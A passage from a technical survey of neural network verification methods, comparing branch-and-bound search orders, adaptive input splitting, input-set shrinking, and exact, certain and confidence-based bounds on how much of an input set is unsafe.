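Ren and colleagues also counted the bounds for two problems on which predictive search was faster than exponential search. These are the averages for the larger one:

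| Path length | Number of paths | Bounds per path, exponential | Bounds per path, predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 1,151 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| 8–15 | 441 | 8.8 | 7.4 |
| 16–40 | 367 | 11.0 | 6.1 |

The results for long paths are close to the 11 and 7 bounds in the depth-20 example. But short paths are so common that the totals are about 12,200 bounds for exponential search and 12,500 for predictive search. The number of bounds therefore does not explain why predictive search was faster on this problem. The time per bound may have differed.

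### Choosing neurons in groups, and using graphics processors

An ordinary verifier computes a bound, scores the neurons, splits the one with the highest score, and repeats. When BMiner jumps several levels, it splits several of the highest-scoring neurons at once, without updating the scores in between. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) notes that well-chosen splits make much more progress than poor ones, so outdated scores could lead to a larger tree. The measured times include any resulting slowdown, but the experiments do not isolate it. Ren and colleagues suggest designing a selection rule that predicts the combined effect of several splits.

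The tests also ran on an eight-core processor, without graphics processors. Complete verifiers can use graphics processors to handle branches in batches, as *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes. If a graphics processor can bound many subproblems in about the time it takes to bound one, skipping some of them may save less time. BMiner could still search many paths in parallel, but each prediction on a path has to wait for the previous bound. Ren and colleagues leave a version for graphics processors to future work.

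### Changing the order of the search

Basic branch and bound is also inefficient because it examines subproblems in the order it created them. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) introduces Oliva, which first examines the subproblems that seem most likely to contain a counterexample.

It gives each unproved subproblem the score

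λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · bound/(lowest bound),

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1, set to 0.5 in the main experiments. A very negative bound raises the score because the over-approximation is further from satisfying the property. Depth raises it because the over-approximation becomes tighter with each split, so a bound that is still negative is more likely to reflect a real violation. In one of the paper's examples, Oliva expands a subproblem with a bound of −2 before its sibling with a bound of −1.8. It finds a counterexample there and avoids two bound computations.

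The greedy version always follows the highest score. Another version uses simulated annealing, which sometimes picks a less promising branch at random, but does so less often as the search continues. This can help when the scores are misleading. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, ABONN, which uses a fixed rule to divide its effort between promising and neglected branches. On one problem, repeated runs of the annealing version found a counterexample that ABONN missed even when ABONN ran past the time limit.

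Exploring subproblems in a good order can save a lot of time when a property is false, because a single counterexample ends the search. When a property is true, the verifier must prove every leaf whatever the order. In the experiments, the greedy version's median speedup over basic branch and bound for false properties was about 2.5 on the base colour-image network and 3 on the deep one. For true properties, the two methods took about the same time.

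The largest speedup was 81-fold, but a good order is not guaranteed. On one problem, the greedy version took about 50 times longer than the basic method.

Much of the benefit may come from searching deep in the tree early. When λ = 1, the score depends only on depth, so the greedy version becomes roughly a depth-first search. In a test on 25 problems from the wide colour-image network, the average speedup was at least 3.39 for every value of λ tried from 0 to 1. The highest average speedup was 4.69, at λ = 0.5.

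### Savings on true and false properties

Ren and colleagues ran Oliva on the same 500 problems as BMiner. These are the totals across the five networks:

| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Total settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 364 | 7 | 371 |
| BMiner, exponential | 366 | 8 | 374 |
| BMiner, predictive | 373 | 12 | 385 |
| Oliva | 284 | 44 | 328 |

BMiner's advantage is mainly on true properties, where it can skip bound computations throughout the tree. Even so, it proved only nine more properties than α,β-CROWN, because saving about a fifth of the time rarely brings an unsolved problem within the time limit.

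When a property is false, BMiner can move down a path quickly, but it does not favor paths that are likely to contain a counterexample. In a network with 512 neurons, exponential search can reach a subproblem with every neuron fixed after computing 11 bounds instead of 513, but this helps only if that subproblem contains a misclassified input.

α,β-CROWN's count of seven is surprisingly low, since it found more counterexamples than any other entrant in the 2025 competition. The test may have run it without the attacks that normally come before its tree search.

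The ranking was very different in Oliva's own evaluation, which used the same five networks but 690 problems. The greedy version settled 539, α,β-CROWN 307 and basic branch and bound 276. Zhang and colleagues used the same bounds and the same rule for choosing neurons in Oliva and the basic method. Reordering does not speed up proofs of true properties, so most of the additional problems Oliva settled probably involved false properties. The proportion of false properties in a benchmark can therefore determine which tool appears better.

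The two methods could be combined, since Oliva determines which subproblem to examine next and BMiner determines how far to jump from it. BMiner could rank its queue of side branches by Oliva's score, which needs a bound for each branch. A side branch has no bound until BMiner examines it, so BMiner would have to either use the latest bound from the path the branch split off from or compute an extra bound for every branch.

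## Dividing the input set finely only where safe and unsafe inputs meet

BMiner and Oliva save time by changing how a verifier moves through its tree, but a verifier that splits the input set can also do so by keeping its boxes large wherever the answer is clear. One bound can settle a large box that lies well away from the decision boundary, so only boxes near that boundary need further splitting. The boxes still cover the whole input set, so a "safe" answer is sound even for networks that fold their inputs. Checking only the faces of the input box would not be sound for those networks.

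The same boxes can show how much of the input set is unsafe and where the unsafe inputs are. Working this out is harder than finding one counterexample, and current methods give bounds or estimates instead of exact values.

### Specification-guided bisection

*Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2018) presents an early form of branch and bound. The algorithm computes interval bounds for a box of inputs and halves the box only if the bounds fail to prove it safe. If such a box is already narrower than a chosen tolerance, the algorithm stops and returns "uncertain". It never returns "unsafe", because it does not test individual inputs.

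The main test used a random network with two inputs and five hidden layers of 10 neurons each. An earlier method by the same researchers divided the input set uniformly into 111,556 boxes and took 294 seconds. Bisection needed 4,095 boxes and took 21 seconds. The time fell by a smaller factor than the number of boxes because bisection also bounds the larger boxes that it then halves. A binary tree with 4,095 leaves contains 8,189 boxes in total, so both methods spent about 2.6 milliseconds per box.

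For a network that predicts the position of a two-jointed robot arm, bisection needed 15 boxes instead of 729. The largest test used a digit classifier with 400 input pixels, of which only the nine in a 3 by 3 corner patch could change. Xiang and colleagues proved that changing these pixels by up to 0.5 did not affect the prediction for any of 5,000 images. One image took 512 bisections. Halving the range of each of the nine pixels once would take 511, so the splitting may have been almost uniform.

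### How many boxes the decision boundary crosses

Suppose the input set is the unit square, with safe inputs to the left of the line x = 1/3 and unsafe inputs to the right. At each level, the verifier cuts every undecided cell into four by halving its width and height, which never puts a grid line at x = 1/3. We assume that the verifier's bounds are exact, so a cell stays undecided only if the line crosses it.

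When the verifier cuts a crossed cell into four, the line crosses two of the new cells and misses the other two. The number of undecided cells therefore doubles at each level, and level j also produces 2ʲ settled cells. After k levels, the total is

(2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ) + 2ᵏ = 3 · 2ᵏ − 2.

For k = 10, this gives 3,070 cells, of which 1,024 are undecided. A uniform grid with cells of the smallest size has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 cells.

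Halving every side of a d-dimensional cell produces 2ᵈ new cells. A flat decision boundary perpendicular to one axis crosses half of them, so the number of undecided cells is multiplied by 2ᵈ⁻¹ at each level and reaches 2^((d−1)k) at level k. Once k is at least 2, the total number of cells, including settled ones, is between two and three times that number.

| Dimensions | Uniform grid, 10 levels | Adaptive splitting, 10 levels | Ratio |
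|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,048,576 | 3,070 | 342 |
| 3 | 1.1 billion | 2.4 million | 439 |
| 5 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.3 × 10¹² | 495 |
| 9 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 511 |

At ten levels, the ratio never exceeds 512 in any number of dimensions, while the number of cells grows roughly a thousandfold with each extra dimension. Adaptive splitting removes one dimension from the exponent, but the number of cells still grows exponentially. On a colour image with 3,072 inputs, a single level of halving would leave 2³⁰⁷¹ undecided cells.

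Real bounds also fail on cells that are near the decision boundary but do not touch it, so a real run would leave more cells than this. However, a verifier does not have to halve every side. If it halved only the horizontal side, ten halvings would confine the line x = 1/3 to one of 11 strips. This would not work for a diagonal line, but the example shows that the choice of cuts can matter as much as the decision to stop cutting settled boxes.

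A verifier that only has to decide whether an unsafe input exists can stop splitting the input set once it finds a counterexample. But one that has to separate all the safe inputs from all the unsafe ones may never finish, because some cells always contain both.

### Shrinking the input set to the possibly unsafe part

A bound that fails to prove a whole box safe may still prove that part of it is safe. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) discards that part before splitting the rest.

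Take the margin

m(x) = x + ReLU(x) + 1.1 on the input set [−1, 1].

The margin m(x) has a true minimum of 0.1, at x = −1. On this interval, ReLU(x) equals 0.5x + e for some error e between 0 and 0.5, so m(x) = 1.5x + 1.1 + e. The lower bound is therefore −0.4, which is too low to prove the whole interval safe. But the margin can be zero or negative only if 1.5x + 1.1 ≤ 0, which means x is at most about −0.733. Every other input is safe, so the verifier keeps only [−1, −0.733]. The neuron is off throughout this piece, so the next bound equals the exact minimum of 0.1. The proof takes two bounds and no splits, whereas halving the interval would take three bounds.

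With more inputs, the method uses zonotopes. Each point in a zonotope is the centre plus a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. A layer changes the centre and the directions but keeps the input's factors, and each approximated neuron adds a new factor for its error. If linear inequalities define the unsafe outputs, they become linear inequalities on the factors. Taking the worst case for the error factors leaves inequalities on the input's factors alone. Any input whose factors violate at least one of these inequalities is safe.

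In the paper's two-input example, this leaves a triangle that covers an eighth of the original square. The program replaces the triangle with a box around it, which covers a quarter of the square. Finding the smallest box would require solving two linear programs per dimension, so the program uses a faster approximation. On 45 ACAS Xu queries, computing the smallest boxes instead increased the average time from 1.0 to 823.3 seconds and reduced the average number of subproblems only from 277.6 to 277.0.

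Shrinking never discards a counterexample, so the property holds on the original set exactly when it holds on what remains. The full algorithm alternates between splitting on an input or a ReLU phase and running eight rounds of shrinking. The table shows the effect on four benchmarks, with subproblem counts and times averaged over the queries that both versions settled.

| Benchmark | Input dimensions | Subproblems, without / with shrinking | Time, without / with | Settled, without / with |
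|---|---|---|---|---|
| tllverifybench | 2 | 117.6 / 110.8 | 18.7 s / 36.1 s | 100% / 100% |
| linearizenn | 4 | 38.0 / 31.5 | 0.4 s / 0.7 s | 100% / 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 1,611 / 652 | 0.7 s / 0.8 s | 99.5% / 99.5% |
| safeNLP | 30 | 4,402 / 1,529 | 1.6 s / 0.3 s | 80.8% / 89.2% |

Shrinking reduced the number of subproblems on all eight benchmarks in the paper, but it did not reduce the average time on the three with five or fewer inputs. Plain splitting is already fast on two of these, and on the third, tllverifybench, shrinking removed too few subproblems to make up for its extra computation. Shrinking did help with the hardest ACAS Xu queries, where the longest time fell from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds.

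Across the eight benchmarks, the version with shrinking found 155 more counterexamples but only 13 more proofs, and all 13 proofs were on safeNLP. On an image-classification benchmark, it raised the number of counterexamples from 54 to 128 and left the number of proofs at 18.

On four of the eight benchmarks, the tool running on a laptop settled as many queries as α,β-CROWN had in the 2024 competition. It settled fewer on the other four, with the largest difference on safeNLP, where α,β-CROWN settled every query.

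### Whether, how much and where

Koller and colleagues' algorithm determines whether an unsafe input exists. It gives the same answer for any two networks that have unsafe inputs, even if one is unsafe on 1% of the input set and the other on 50%. Engineers who want to choose the safer network need to know how much of the set is unsafe. If they want to override a controller only in dangerous situations, they also need to know where the unsafe inputs are.

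Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that counting the unsafe inputs exactly is #P-complete when inputs have a fixed number of digits. Problems in the class #P involve counting solutions, each of which a computer can check quickly. Counting unsafe inputs belongs to this class because running the network once is enough to check whether an input is unsafe.

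The hardness proof relies on a one-to-one match between the solutions of a 3-SAT formula and the unsafe inputs of a network. The encoding described earlier also gives such a match if we call an input unsafe when it meets both output conditions, because only the formula's solutions meet both. For example, a formula with 12 solutions gives a network with 12 unsafe inputs. A fast algorithm for counting unsafe inputs would therefore also count the solutions of any 3-SAT formula quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

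Isolated points have no volume, but adding a first layer to the network makes the unsafe volume equally hard to compute. The layer replaces each input x with ReLU(3x − 1) − ReLU(3x − 2), so every value from 0 to 1/3 becomes 0 and every value from 2/3 to 1 becomes 1. With n variables, each solution then corresponds to a cube of volume 1/3ⁿ, and multiplying the exact unsafe volume by 3ⁿ gives the number of solutions.

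Marzari and colleagues also give an exact counting algorithm. For each box, it runs a complete verifier twice, once to look for an unsafe input and once to look for a safe one. If both searches succeed, it halves the box; otherwise the box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The algorithm took more than three hours on networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. It did not finish within 24 hours on networks of the same width with five or ten inputs, or on ACAS Xu.

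### Certain bounds on the probability of safety

A verifier can stop before it has separated all the safe inputs from the unsafe ones and still give a useful bound on the share of safe inputs. If every input in the unit square is equally likely, the ten-level run above proves that this share is between 341/1024 and 342/1024, or between about 0.3330 and 0.3340. The difference between the two bounds is the total area of the undecided cells.

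*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* applies this idea to inputs with Gaussian noise. Its "hulls" are boxes aligned with the noise distribution, so a short formula gives the probability that the input falls inside each one.

1. Take the undecided box with the highest probability and run the network on random inputs from it.
2. If some of these inputs are safe and others unsafe, draw more samples and favour those whose outputs lie close to the edge of the safe set.
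3. Fit a regression tree to the samples. The tree makes a series of cuts, each at a fixed value of one input, so that the samples in each resulting box have similar outputs.
4. Use CROWN, a bound-propagation method, to test whether each new box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Boxes that are neither proved safe nor proved unsafe remain undecided.

The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability of safety, and 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. Both bounds are certain because the samples only determine where to cut. Poorly chosen samples can waste time but cannot make a bound wrong. The undecided boxes contain every part of the decision boundary in the searched region, so they give an approximate map of it.

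The table shows the smallest and largest gaps between the two bounds in each set of main experiments. ProbStar is an earlier tool for ReLU networks. All times are for parallel runs. ProbStar used only CPUs, while the new method also used a GPU.

| Network and property | Inputs | Gap, new method | Time | Gap, ProbStar | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu 1-6 | 5 | 0.015 | 47 s | 0.063 | 316 s |
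| ACAS Xu 3-7 | 5 | 0.076 | 386 s | 0.086 | 465 s |
| Rocket lander 1, left tilt | 9 | 0.079 | 13 s | 0.357 | 117 s |
| Rocket lander 0, right tilt | 9 | 0.652 | 34 s | 0.715 | 141 s |

A basic branch-and-bound method, which always halves the longest side, timed out after two hours on all nine ACAS Xu networks. It finished within 30 minutes on two of the nine tanh versions of these networks. The new method was 17 and 21 times faster on those two and produced slightly smaller gaps.

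The first row of the table may make the method look better than it is, because the researchers chose the settings for all the ACAS Xu tests by trying 250 combinations on network 1-6. The last row leaves the probability of safety almost unknown. The researchers acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with dimension in the worst case, and that a box can need many cuts even when the decision boundary crosses only a small part of it.

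The stopping rule also explains why large gaps remain. The paper proves that the algorithm can bring the gap below any chosen ε by continuing until the undecided boxes have a total probability below ε. The experiments instead stopped when no single undecided box had a probability above a threshold, which was 10⁻⁵ for ACAS Xu. A gap of 0.076 therefore means more than 7,600 small boxes remained undecided.

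The new method had a smaller gap than ProbStar in every comparison, but on ACAS Xu this was entirely due to better lower bounds. ProbStar's upper bound was tighter on eight of the nine networks and equal on the other. Since both tools give guaranteed bounds, a user can take the better bound from each. For network 1-6, combining the new method's lower bound of 0.9847 with ProbStar's upper bound of 0.9972 reduces the gap to 0.0125.

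### Bounds that hold with a stated confidence

CountingProVe, a randomised method by Marzari and colleagues, avoids searching the whole input set. It samples unsafe inputs, cuts the input box at their median along one axis, and keeps one of the two parts at random. After s such cuts, the remaining box is small enough to count its unsafe inputs exactly. The method multiplies this count by 2ˢ to estimate the total for the original set.

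The cuts may divide the unsafe inputs unevenly, so a single estimate can be far from the true count. But each unsafe input remains after s random choices with probability 1/2ˢ, so the estimate is correct on average. The method then divides the estimate by a safety factor of 2^β. By Markov's inequality, the result exceeds the true count with probability below 1/2^β. Taking the smallest result from t independent runs reduces that probability to below 1/2^(βt). The same procedure applied to safe inputs gives an upper bound on the unsafe share.

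The experiments used β = 0.02 and t = 350, so each bound holds with at least 99.2% confidence. The paper gives the same confidence for both bounds together, but its argument guarantees only 98.4%, because either bound could fail. For ACAS Xu network 2-7, the method took four hours to place the unsafe share between 2.35% and 5.22%. For a network with ten inputs, it took five hours and gave a range of 74.25% to 77.23%.

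### Mapping the safe and unsafe inputs

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that the network maps into it. A verifier can bound a preimage from inside, with a set that contains only inputs in the preimage, or from outside, with a set that contains all of them. Koller and colleagues' shrunken input set is an outer bound on the unsafe preimage.

Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) compute both kinds of bound in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*. Their tool, PREMAP2, finds a linear function that is never greater than the margin on a box and keeps the part of the box where this function is non-negative, so the whole box does not have to be safe. If the margin were affine on the unit square from earlier, a single linear bound could describe the safe side exactly, without splitting.

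PREMAP2 splits on ReLU phases because splitting inputs works poorly in high dimensions. It handles colour images in which a patch of 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels can take any colours, giving 27 to 108 free inputs. In the harder cases, it reached its target within ten minutes about three times as often as its predecessor.

The inner and outer bounds are certain, but their volumes are estimates. An engineer may want to check whether at least 90% of the input set is safe. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) describes such a check, which computes the volume of the input set exactly, while the corresponding check in *PREMAP* (2024) estimates that volume. Björklund and colleagues add confidence intervals for the estimated volumes. With 2,000 samples per subproblem, the 90% intervals were less than one percent wide on most tasks.

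Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, accept a map that is not certain to be correct. Their method, RF-ProVe, fits many small decision trees to random samples and collects the boxes in which every sample has the required output. It then tests a box with n fresh samples and rejects it if any fail. If more than 0.5% of a box had the wrong output, the probability that all n samples pass would be below 0.995ⁿ, which is less than 0.1% for n = 1,379.

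On Dubinsrejoin, an aerospace control task, RF-ProVe covered 90.1% of the preimage with 136 boxes in 66 seconds, but 0.3% of the boxes' volume lay outside the preimage. The original PREMAP covered 78.7% with 1,002 polytopes in 656 seconds and included no inputs outside the preimage.

RF-ProVe's stated confidence is too high for two reasons. The 99.9% applies to each box separately, so the chance that at least one accepted box exceeds the stated error limit grows with the number of boxes tested. The algorithm also accepts a box without fresh samples if it already contains n training samples. Those samples are not an independent test, because the boxes were selected for having training samples with the same label. The measured errors were at most 0.3% on all four tasks, but showing that a box may be 0.5% unsafe does not show that every input in it is safe.
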